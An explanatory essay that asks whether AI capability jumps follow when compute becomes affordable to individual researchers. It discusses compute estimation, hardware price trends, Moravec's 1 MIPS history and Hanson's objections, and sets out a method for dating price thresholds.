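# Do AI capability jumps follow when compute becomes affordable to individual researchers?

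## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to get machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or proving a theorem. Some AI abilities improved slowly for decades and then a great deal within a year or two, and researchers disagree about why these jumps came when they did. One proposed explanation is the price of computing power, or compute. On this view, a jump comes soon after the compute it needs becomes cheap enough for a single researcher or a small laboratory. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued similarly in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI machines improve at the pace that researchers get access to faster hardware.

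AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, shows why the view is attractive. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, trained it in a bedroom at his parents' house on a computer with two graphics cards, according to the historian Hansen Hsu (*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, 2025). *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton) reports that training took five to six days. A variant won that year's ImageNet contest, a test of labelling photographs, with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

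Did this happen in 2012 because cards like those had recently become affordable? If so, is AlexNet typical of AI breakthroughs, or only the best-known one? Answering these questions requires some terms, because whether a result is affordable depends on how much computing it needs, what that computing costs, and how fast both change.

### Counting the work of training

Most leading AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight. Training sets these weights. The network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures how far that output is from the right one, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Modern models go through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio,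 Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Compute is usually measured in FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store decimals. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s.

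*Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, covers two common ways to estimate training compute. One is to count operations. Passing an example forward through the network takes about two FLOP per connection, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to correct the weights takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of weights times the number of examples, counting an example again each time the network sees it. Training a language model with one billion weights on a single pass through 20 billion fragments of text takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

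Researchers can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the chips' total running time by their peak speed and by the share of that peak they reached, typically 30% to 50% in large training runs. For ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020, Epoch AI multiplied 2,500 chip-days by a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed 30% of that peak, which gave 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction in the estimates it marks as confident, and a factor of about 31 in the speculative ones.

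An ordinary processor does only a few of these operations at a time. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does thousands at once, because drawing a video-game scene means repeating the same calculation across the whole screen. Training a neural network needs the same kind of repetitive arithmetic, so GPUs became the main hardware for AI. Krizhevsky used two GPUs. Bengio and colleagues report that the main stage of training now uses tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or similar chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

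Training compute excludes the failed runs that came before the final one. Hsu writes that Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it, which at five or six days a run allows sixty or seventy attempts. A researcher has to be able to afford all of them, so an individual budget here means what one researcher or small laboratory can spend on a whole project. Because a student can spend far less than a well-funded laboratory, it makes sense to test budgets of $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 in constant dollars.

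### How a result gets cheaper

The cost of reaching a given result falls for two reasons. Hardware gives more computing speed per dollar, which is price-performance. And researchers find methods that reach the same result with less compute, which is algorithmic progress. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, join the two in a short formula. Let *i* be the dollars a developer spends, let the function *f_h* (hardware) turn dollars into operations, and let *f_a* (algorithms) turn operations into performance *p*. Then

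*p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)).

If either function improves, developers can train a better model for the same money or an equally good one for less. Together, such improvements cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Price-performance is the steadier of the two. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it as FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar at purchase. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling about every two years for AI chips between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI finds that it has grown about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, but the growth was uneven. Price-performance stayed almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as a new generation of chips took over.

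A chip can cost more even as its price-performance improves. Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, on Epoch AI's figures, but one GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much. Even the older H100 sold for around $26,000 in 2025. A company buying thousands of chips gets the full benefit of the improvement, while someone with $10,000 has to rent or buy a weaker chip.

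Algorithmic progress is faster and much harder to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to measure it, either by the fall in compute needed for a fixed ability or by the rise in ability at a fixed amount of compute. A common estimate is that the compute needed falls threefold a year, but published figures range from 3-fold to 60-fold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI.

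*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains to two innovations, a new network design and a better balance between model size and data. The gains from both depend on the scale of training. If that is right, people who train small models have benefited much less from algorithmic progress than the usual averages suggest.

An AI ability becomes affordable much sooner when algorithms improve as well as hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses round figures of 1.3 times a year for hardware price-performance and 3 times a year for algorithms. Together, these make a given ability 3.9 times cheaper each year, so a training run that costs $10 million today would cost $10,000 in about five years. With hardware improvement alone, that would take 26 years.

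A price threshold is the date when a given amount of compute first cost no more than a stated budget. Because the definition fixes the number of operations, the date depends only on the price of compute, which falls more slowly than the cost of achieving a given result. That seems right for studying breakthroughs. More efficient ways to achieve a result can be used only after someone has worked out how to achieve it, so algorithmic progress helps those who repeat a breakthrough more than those who make it.

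### Three explanations and what they predict

A capability jump is a gain on a measured task much larger than the earlier trend predicts for the same period. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, such as how well a model predicts the next word, from capabilities, such as solving coding problems; performance improves continuously, while capabilities may appear abruptly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Jared Kaplan, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, a continuous measure that reflects how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Loss fell over time, but it does not depend on the later stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a jump on such tasks could occur even while loss followed a steady trend.

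The lag is the time between a price threshold and the jump that supposedly follows from it.

According to the cheap-access explanation, jumps happen because many researchers can afford to experiment. The mechanism, as Karthik Tadepalli (2026) describes it in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, is that researchers make software progress by trying ideas and seeing which ones work, which they cannot do without compute. When the price of compute falls far enough, people with unusual ideas can test them without anyone else's permission or money.

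On the largest-budget explanation, capability jumps come from the best-funded projects, which use more compute than anyone before. The same mechanism could be involved, since a rich laboratory can also run many experiments, including some that nobody else can. The two explanations differ on whether many people with modest machines will find things that a few people with enormous machines miss. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) raised a version of this question in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asking Moravec whether the median researcher's computer or the largest one available drives progress. The computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) made the best-known general case for compute in *The Bitter Lesson*, arguing that methods that exploit it win in the long run because its cost keeps falling. His argument is compatible with either explanation.

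Under the other-causes explanation, jumps come mainly from data, ideas or software, and the price of compute has little effect on when they happen. For example, a field may have had enough affordable compute for years before somebody assembled the right dataset.

| Explanation | Who makes the breakthrough | What it costs | When it comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap access | A single researcher or small laboratory, perhaps several at about the same time | No more than an individual budget | Soon after the price threshold |
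| Largest budget | One of the best-funded organisations | Close to the most anyone has spent on such a project | Before the threshold; individuals catch up years later |
| Other causes | Whoever first has the missing data, idea or software | Almost anything | At no regular distance from the threshold |

AlexNet alone is not enough to decide between them. Its training on a bedroom computer fits the idea of cheap access. But Krizhevsky and colleagues described their network as one of the largest of its type to date, so it was near the front of its field in computing, if not in money spent. Hsu also gives equal weight to ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group completed in 2009, without which there would have been nothing to train on.

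### Necessary, triggering or spreading

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three claims about cheap compute that need different evidence.

The weakest claim about breakthroughs is that cheap compute is necessary, meaning that the jump could not have happened while the computing was expensive. This is compatible with a twenty-year lag between compute becoming cheap and the jump, because a necessary condition can be met long before the jump happens. The claim is easily confused with the claim that a large amount of compute is necessary. If a company spends $50 million on a training run and gets a capability jump, the jump may well have been impossible with less compute, but it did not depend on compute being cheap.

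The claim that cheap compute triggers a jump is much stronger. It requires the fall in price to cause the breakthrough, and the lag between them should be short. Because prices fall almost continuously, a $10,000 budget can buy some new quantity of computing every year, and a person looking back from a breakthrough will always find a threshold that was crossed just before it. A test of the claim therefore has to use the threshold for the computation that the breakthrough actually used, and it has to count thresholds that passed without a breakthrough as evidence too.

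The remaining claim, that cheap compute spreads an ability that already exists, is the best supported of the three. Pilz and colleagues note that training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given benchmark level has also fallen, by a factor of about five to ten each year. But none of this shows that cheap compute produces anything new. In the model that Pilz and colleagues propose, the same improvements that let small groups reach an old result also let the largest spenders reach a better one, so abilities spread while the leaders stay ahead. The lead shrinks only where a task has a ceiling, as with reading handwritten digits, where accuracy passed 99% in the early 2000s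 and further gains hardly matter.

An ability can also spread without anyone repeating the expensive training that first produced it. A company may publish a trained model's weights for others to download, or a small laboratory may use distillation, which Bengio and colleagues describe as training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Training the student can cost very little, but someone else has already paid to train the teacher, so anyone who counts only the student's cost will mistake a copied ability for a cheap breakthrough.

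The answer can help forecasters decide whether to watch the price of consumer graphics cards or the budgets of the largest data centres. It can also help regulators judge how long rules about large computing clusters can work. *The Closing Window* warns that compute-based governance would likely become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Restricting compute may also slow the algorithmic progress that would make such training possible, since researchers need compute to test new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) addresses this point.

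Surprisingly little research has addressed this question directly. In *Research topic*, an agenda for research that could help forecast AI, AI Impacts judged the relation between hardware and software progress a high priority on which little seemed to have been done. The group's *Possible Empirical Investigations* also proposes separating hardware gains from software gains on problems such as chess. One proposal in *Research topic* would test the claim of necessity almost directly by applying modern methods to a 1980s problem on 1980s hardware and comparing the result with what researchers achieved at the time. The group guessed that this would take 2,000 hours.

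A shorter proposed project, at about 80 hours, was to search for natural experiments, in which circumstances changed one factor and left the others roughly the same. The useful ones would be applications where the hardware stayed much the same for a long time and then suddenly improved. AI Impacts expected such cases to be hard to find and hard to interpret.

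## Moravec's claim that AI progress follows researchers' computers, and Hanson's objections

Moravec first made a version of this argument as a student at Stanford. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he found that the computers of the day were about a million times less powerful than the nervous systems of intelligent animals, and blamed the gap for disappointing progress in AI. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough, and that the ideas of the time might prove inadequate even with a billion times the power. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

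By 1998 Moravec had two more decades of evidence. He measured computer speed in MIPS (million instructions per second), where an instruction is one basic step of a program, such as adding two numbers.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

According to Moravec, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. As computing got cheaper, AI laboratories bought more and cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

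In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers available, such as the IBM 704. The first reasoning and translation programs were disappointing, but the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 frightened the US government into funding the field, with enough money for medium-sized machines. Funding fell sharply as the Vietnam War wound down, and laboratories used ageing PDP-10s for most of the 1970s. Stanford got a 1.5 MIPS machine late in that decade only because the manufacturer donated it. Funding improved in the early 1980s, but more groups now shared it. By the middle of the decade each researcher could have a workstation, so they no longer had to wait for a shared machine, but their programs had no more computing power than before.

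| Period | Typical AI machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | Comparable to a 1990s supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | About $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

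The 1970s price comes from *Power and Presence* (1998), a chapter of the book Moravec was then writing. The chapter prices mid-1960s machines at $10 million, well above the paper's figure.

On this account, the freeze ended in 1990 because nobody needed a computer cheaper than $1,000. Researchers then kept spending about the same on each machine and got a faster one every year. According to Moravec, the computing power available to individual AI programs reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998, roughly doubling each year.

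Moravec ties particular abilities to computer speeds. Programs that could read most printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, as widely available computers reached 10 MIPS. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples came with speeds above 100 MIPS. In 1992 Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which transcribed continuous speech from any English speaker with a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15 MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits. Navlab, a self-driving vehicle, followed roads on long trips using about 100 MIPS.

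The list also includes a mathematical proof. In 1996 a program called EQP, running at Argonne National Laboratory, proved a conjecture in Boolean algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. EQP took five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years, and few researchers would have started it without knowing that it would produce a proof.

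Mobile robots make the best case for the argument, because builders attempted similar tasks at very different speeds. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, recalls that in about 1980 the Stanford Cart, a robot guided by cameras, took five hours to cover 30 metres of an obstacle course. In the early 1990s, robots with 10 MIPS mapped and navigated corridors in real time. A robot has to interpret what it sees before the scene changes, so a faster computer can make an impractical robot usable. Better algorithms also contributed. In 1992 Moravec's group found ways to cut the computation needed for three-dimensional mapping a hundredfold, a gain equal to nearly seven years of yearly doublings in computer speed.

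### Computer chess

The freeze did not affect chess programs. A winning machine brought its maker millions of dollars' worth of free advertising, so from 1960 onwards IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored computer chess, and several lent programmers time on their best machines. Moravec charts a steady climb in the programs' ratings, from 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2700 in 1997. In May of that year, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

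Deep Blue used 256 special-purpose chips, directed by a computer with 32 processors, to examine 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed 3.2 million MIPS to match Deep Blue. Moravec rounds this to 3 million, about 6,000 times the power he gives a typical AI program in 1998. The figure applies only to chess, since Deep Blue offered about 1,000 MIPS for anything else. *AI's Sudden Boil*, the caption to a later version of his chart, explains that he placed all special-purpose chess machines this way, at the speed a general-purpose computer would need to imitate them.

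Chess favours the largest-budget explanation. Chess programs kept improving through decades in which, on Moravec's account, most of AI stood still. This supports his belief that computing power matters, but the programs improved on machines that no individual could have bought. Moravec argued that AI research had to wait for supercomputer power to become affordable, since nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one human being. Chess programmers did not have to wait, because somebody was willing to pay for the computing power.

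Small groups still did much of the inventing. Ken Thompson designed Deep Blue's ancestor, Belle, at Bell Labs in the 1970s, and students at Carnegie Mellon built the intermediate machine, Deep Thought. IBM's contribution was largely scale. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who commented on the paper alongside Hanson, guessed in March 1998 that an engineer could match Deep Blue by adding less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips to a high-end desktop computer. IBM came first, as the largest-budget explanation predicts, but if Clemmensen was right, a small laboratory could afford the hardware to beat the world champion less than a year later.

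### Whose computer sets the pace?

Hanson noticed that the 1 MIPS record compares some of the world's best machines in 1960 with an ordinary researcher's workstation in 1990. If progress depends on the median researcher's computer, he argued, a funder could speed it up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest, and he asked whether Moravec would recommend that. If progress instead depends on the largest machine available to anyone in AI, Moravec had to show what that machine was between 1960 and 1990, and his paper does so only for chess.

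The largest machines of the period were much faster than 1 MIPS. *Millions of instructions per second*, an encyclopedia's table of processor speeds, lists the CDC 6600 at 10 MIPS in 1965 and the Cray-1 at 160 MIPS in 1975. Moravec replied that AI researchers had no access to them. He said that nearly all were in nuclear weapons laboratories or at the National Security Agency, and that all the money AI had spent on computers over decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer. A lesser reason, he said, was that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they did not need such computing power.

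Hanson's counterexample was the Connection Machine, a computer built from thousands of small processors, which he believed AI researchers had used before 1990. Several AI laboratories received a version with 4,096 processors, the CM-2, and Moravec spent a sabbatical at the manufacturer in 1992 trying to fit his robot-mapping program onto it. He tried half a dozen ways but never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work, because the processors were slow to pass data to one another. Two workstations like the 20 MIPS one on his desk would have done as well. Other users had the same trouble, and the laboratories' CM-2s sat mostly idle. Moravec said this was typical of special-purpose machines for computer vision, which took about five years to become usable, by which time ordinary computers offered the same power for less.

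This is the best argument in the exchange for the importance of affordable computers. A supercomputer that a researcher can use only occasionally, with awkward software, may be less useful than a modest machine always on the desk. If so, the MIPS of the field's largest computer overstate what researchers could do with it.

Moravec partly accepted the argument about firing people. Transferring the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the remaining 1% would have given those sites a hundred times the computing power, or about a seven-year lead, but he thought the political backlash would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that the remaining sites would still have ten times as much power as before, so by Moravec's logic even that would have been an improvement. Hanson's point is stronger for most of the period in dispute, because the seven-year estimate is based on computers doubling in power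 every year, as they did in the late 1990s. Before 1980 they doubled about every two years, by Moravec's own figures, so a hundredfold advantage would have been worth about thirteen years. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computing power, but maintained that computing determined the pace of progress in current circumstances.

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of fields. Chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition had all improved with faster machines, but Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they expected processor speed to limit progress there. They had instead chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. Moravec's examples would therefore show that speed matters, because they came from fields that were limited by speed.

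Moravec thought those researchers had misjudged intelligence by trying to copy conscious thought. Most thought, he argued, is unconscious and needs both vast computing power and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec never fully answered, though he agreed that larger AI systems would need far more data collection and experiment than anyone had yet attempted. One of his own examples, Sphinx II, suggests why the question mattered. It learned from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers, and researchers would still have had to collect those recordings even if they had faster processors.

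### Fewer researchers with bigger computers

Ten days into the exchange, Moravec turned his intuition into a small model. It assumes that a researcher and a fully supported workstation each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation offers 100 MIPS in year 1, computing power is proportional to spending, and the cost of a given amount halves every year. Full human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the human brain. He expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 by the 2020s.

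The model starts with 1,000 researchers, each with one workstation, at a total cost of $200 million a year. AI requires machines a million times faster, which takes about twenty doublings, so it arrives in year 20. Moravec then considers cutting the number of researchers to 500, 125 or 10 and giving those who remain more computing.

His arithmetic contains a slip. He assumes that firing half the staff doubles the computing power of each remaining researcher, but this counts only the reassigned workstations and leaves the saved salaries unspent. With 500 researchers on the original budget, each has $400,000 a year, which leaves $300,000 for computing after salary, three times the original amount. In general, if a fraction *f* of the researchers stay, each gets 2/*f* − 1 times the original computing power. The arrival date then moves earlier by one doubling time for each doubling in that multiple.

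| Researchers | Computing per researcher (Moravec) | Computing per researcher (full budget) | Arrival (Moravec) | Arrival (full budget) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 1× | Year 20 | Year 20 |
| 500 | 2× | 3× | Year 19 | Year 18.4 |
| 125 | 8× | 15× | Year 17 | Year 16.1 |
| 10 | 100× | 199× | Year 14 | Year 12.4 |

The correction helps Hanson's side a little. It changes the date by at most about two years, and part of that is rounding. The change is small because, when prices halve annually, doubling the budget makes the same compute affordable only one year earlier.

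A much larger assumption is that the survivors can make all the necessary discoveries in time. Researchers put in 20,000 person-years of work before AI arrives in the first scenario, but ten people put in only 140 in the last, so each would have to make discoveries about 140 times as fast. Moravec did not believe they could, writing that many contributions depend on luck and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets."

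That is a good reason to want many researchers, but it doesn't fit well with his history of the field. Between 1960 and 1990, falling prices gave more and more AI researchers their own machines, so the field had more chances at a breakthrough every year. By his account, it made very little progress until each machine became faster. If he is right about those decades, letting more people experiment is not enough unless the experiments are large enough to work.

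### The production function

Hanson replied that the model was only a start and needed a production function, a formula for calculating the number of successful experiments per year from the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. With that function, the number of successes required and the rate at which hardware improves, one could calculate the best research plan. Without it, the model allowed absurd plans. If adding researchers never made each of them less productive, the cheapest plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap enough.

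Economists have since tried to estimate something close to this. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, use a standard form,

*Y* = *A* *K*^α *L*^(1−α),

where *Y* is research output, *K* is the total stock of computing power, *L* is the number of researchers and *A* is a measure of productivity. They set α at 0.20, because pay accounts for about 80% of the value that American research organisations produce. A 1% increase in computing then raises output by 0.2%, and a 1% increase in researchers raises it by 0.8%. With that value the formula roughly tracks long records of AI papers, patents and chess ratings.

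Under the formula, firing researchers in Moravec's scenarios would reduce research output, with the whole budget spent, to 62% of its original level with 500 researchers, 21% with 125 and 3% with ten. The best use of the $200 million would be to employ more researchers, 1,600 in total, and give each a $25,000 machine, which would raise output by 21%.

But this result depends heavily on the form of the equation. The equation sets no minimum computer size, so enough slow machines can always replace a fast one, whereas Moravec's model rests almost entirely on such a minimum. Taking α from payrolls also assumes that managers already divide their budgets in the best way, which is part of what Hanson wanted to find out. The fit is also loose. Douglas and Verstyuk find that papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while machine-learning benchmark scores and chess performance grew several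 times faster.

Evidence from modern laboratories is no more decisive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This elasticity measures how strongly a laboratory shifts from staff to compute when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. If it is above 1, each can largely replace the other, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds research back no matter how much of the other the laboratory has.

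When Whitfill and Wu counted raw compute, their estimate of how easily compute can replace researchers was 2.58, which suggests that a small staff with very large computers could do the work of a much larger one. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, the estimate was −0.10, effectively zero, meaning that researchers and large experiments are useful only together. The data consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves a full account of what compute does in AI research to future work, and nobody has yet produced the function Hanson asked for nearly three decades ago.

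### How much the 1 MIPS record can show

Moravec alone chose the machines in this record, and his accounts differ slightly. *Power and Presence* puts the computing power available to AI programs at "over 100 MIPS" in 1997, while the paper puts it at 500 MIPS by 1998. At a doubling a year, that difference is small. A bigger problem is that Moravec credits the text-reading programs to the 10 MIPS computers widely available at the end of the 1980s, when he says AI researchers were still limited to 1 MIPS.

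Larger collections of cases show a quite different trend. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the training compute of 19 milestone systems from 1952 to 2010 and finds that it doubled about every 21 months. At that rate, compute would grow by a factor of about 120,000 over the thirty years of the freeze, almost exactly the growth that Moravec says AI missed. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports a similar doubling time, about two years, for 1959 to 2012. It also finds that AI winters, when funding and enthusiasm collapsed, had little effect on the compute used to train models.

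The two kinds of record measure different things, so both could be partly right. Moravec recorded speed, but a researcher can also raise training compute by running the same machine for longer. At the slowest growth rate that Sevilla and colleagues consider plausible, training compute grows about 5,000-fold over thirty years, the difference between a one-minute run and one of three and a half days. Their central estimate would stretch the minute to almost three months, which makes longer runs harder to believe as a general explanation. More probably, the people behind the best-known learning systems used better computers than the typical AI laboratory had, in which case the flat line describes only Hanson's median researcher.

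Computing was not the only thing that changed. By Moravec's own account, AI lost funding partly because it looked unpromising, so poor results were partly a cause of the weak computers as well as an effect. Prevailing opinion mattered too, since people who believed 1 MIPS was enough had little reason to push for more. And as machines got faster in the 1990s, programs also began to learn from large sets of examples instead of relying on rules written by hand. Moravec regards this as a consequence of faster hardware, which is plausible. But the two changes came together, and the record contains only one period when researchers' computing power stalled and one when it grew again, which is too little to separate their effects.

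The claim that speed was necessary is still convincing for robots and computer vision. Moravec remembers that on a 1 MIPS machine a single image filled the memory and serious analysis took hours. Neither more funding nor a change in research fashion would have let such a machine steer a van. There is much less evidence that falling prices trigger breakthroughs. The price of 1 MIPS fell to $100,000, then $10,000, then $1,000 within about a decade, and Moravec reports no jump after the first two drops. The relevant price thresholds for the abilities he lists are those for 10, 50 or 100 MIPS.

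## How to date a price threshold and recognise a capability jump

Moravec matched abilities to computer speeds by judgement, using machines he had picked himself. In a better test of the cheap-access explanation, two people working separately would get roughly the same date for the same threshold. One procedure for doing this has six steps.

1. Fix the budget in constant dollars, and the longest time a project may take, before looking at any breakthrough.
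2. Estimate how many FLOP the breakthrough used, and work out what they would have cost at each year's prices.
3. Find the price threshold, the first year in which that cost came within the budget.
4. Choose a measure of the ability, and decide how large a gain has to be to count as a jump.
5. Set the longest lag at which a jump still counts as following the threshold.
6. Compare how often jumps came within that lag with how often they came at other times, and count every threshold that no jump followed.

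### From FLOP to dollars

The cost of a training run is

cost = FLOP ÷ effective FLOP per dollar.

A GPU's effective speed is its peak speed times its utilisation, the share of the peak that it reaches in practice. If a GPU with a peak speed of *s* FLOP per second runs at utilisation *u* and rents for *r* dollars an hour, a dollar buys 3,600 × *s* × *u* ÷ *r* FLOP.

The Transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, makes a good worked example. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 and trained every model in their paper on one machine with eight P100 GPUs, which had a combined peak speed of about 85 trillion FLOP/s. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* adds up the training of all those models, including the variants that the team built only for comparison, and arrives at 4 × 10^19 FLOP. At 30% utilisation the time needed is

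4 × 10^19 ÷ (8.5 × 10^13 × 0.3) ≈ 1.6 million seconds,

or about 18 days. Eight GPUs running for 18 days make about 3,500 GPU-hours.

Those hours would have cost $3,500 at an assumed 2017 rental rate of $1 per GPU-hour, $7,000 at $2, and $10,500 at $3, which is just over a $10,000 budget. They would have fit a $1,000 budget only if a P100 rented for less than 29 cents an hour.

Buying the chips gives an even wider range of answers. Epoch AI's figures for chip performance and price imply that a P100 cost about $9,000 at launch, in 2025 dollars. A researcher could buy eight, or buy one and wait eight times as long. A laboratory that keeps its cards busy for three years could charge the project only for the hours the project used.

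| How the researcher pays | Cost | Smallest test budget that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cards kept busy for three years | $1,200 | $10,000 |
| Rent at $1 per GPU-hour | $3,500 | $10,000 |
| Buy one card and wait 146 days | $9,000 | $10,000 |
| Rent at $3 per GPU-hour | $10,500 | $100,000 |
| Buy eight cards | $72,000 | $100,000 |

The purchase figures leave out electricity and the computer that holds the cards. Even so, the most expensive route costs sixty times as much as the cheapest for the same computation. For a test about individuals, the fairest choice is probably the cheaper of renting and buying outright, since a newcomer can't share costs with a busy laboratory. The time limit matters because without one, a patient enough person with a single card could afford almost any computation.

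Renting has not always been realistic. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) estimated that cloud computing cost about a hundred times as much as other forms of computing in 2015, and that its price had roughly halved by late 2017. The rented machine in that comparison had no GPU, so the gap for neural networks was smaller. Even so, a threshold for the early 2010s should normally use purchase prices.

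### Failed runs, memory and wages

The Transformer total covers only the runs that the team published, so *Compute Requirements* treats it as a lower bound. If the unpublished runs used as much compute as the published ones, the true cost was double. If price-performance improves 1.3-fold a year, doubling the cost makes the threshold date 2.6 years later. AlexNet took sixty or seventy training attempts, which suggests that the true cost can be far more than double the cost of the published runs.

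A GPU can be fast and cheap enough for a training run but have too little memory. During training, it has to hold the network's weights and the numbers used to update them. This usually takes about 16 bytes per weight, so a network with ten billion weights needs about 160 gigabytes, not counting the memory for training examples. An RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes. Researchers can split a network across several cards or keep part of it in slower memory, but both lower utilisation. The price threshold therefore has to be based on hardware that could have held the model.

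It is harder to decide whether to count wages. The Transformer paper had eight authors. At $100,000 a year each, the round figure Moravec used in his model, their pay for just those 18 days comes to about $40,000, several times the rent on the GPUs. The test leaves wages out because the cheap-access explanation concerns people who have time to experiment but lack the machines. Still, the comparison is weak evidence against the idea that prices trigger breakthroughs. When compute is a small part of a project's cost, halving its price will not change many decisions about whether to start.

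### How fast prices have fallen

The date of a threshold also depends on how quickly compute gets cheaper, and published rates vary widely. The last column of the table gives the time it takes for the price of a computation to fall from $10,000 to $1,000.

| Record | Period | Yearly gain | Years to get ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, long-run trend | 25 years before 2017 | 1.78× | 4 |
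| AI Impacts, GPU benchmark scores | To early 2017 | 1.21× | 12 |
| Pilz and colleagues, AI chips | 2006–2021 | 1.41× | 6.6 |
| Round figure in *Compute Requirements* | Recent years | 1.3× | 8.8 |
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.49× | 5.8 |

Part of the disagreement comes from poor data. AI Impacts found that sellers often quote a theoretical peak speed, that some figures are given without a measurement method, and that many machines have no recorded launch price. Grace (2017), who worked on that investigation, wrote that such noise hardly matters over a trend spanning many orders of magnitude, but could completely hide half an order of magnitude of recent progress. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about three, which equals more than four years of progress at 1.3-fold a year.

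The date of a price threshold also depends on number format. Our World in Data measures speed in 32-bit arithmetic so that old and new GPUs are comparable. Newer chips are often much faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so researchers who can train with those get more compute per dollar than the series shows. Epoch AI instead multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number. On that measure, a chip that does twice as many operations with numbers half as long scores the same in both formats, even though a researcher who can use the shorter numbers gets twice as many FLOP per dollar.

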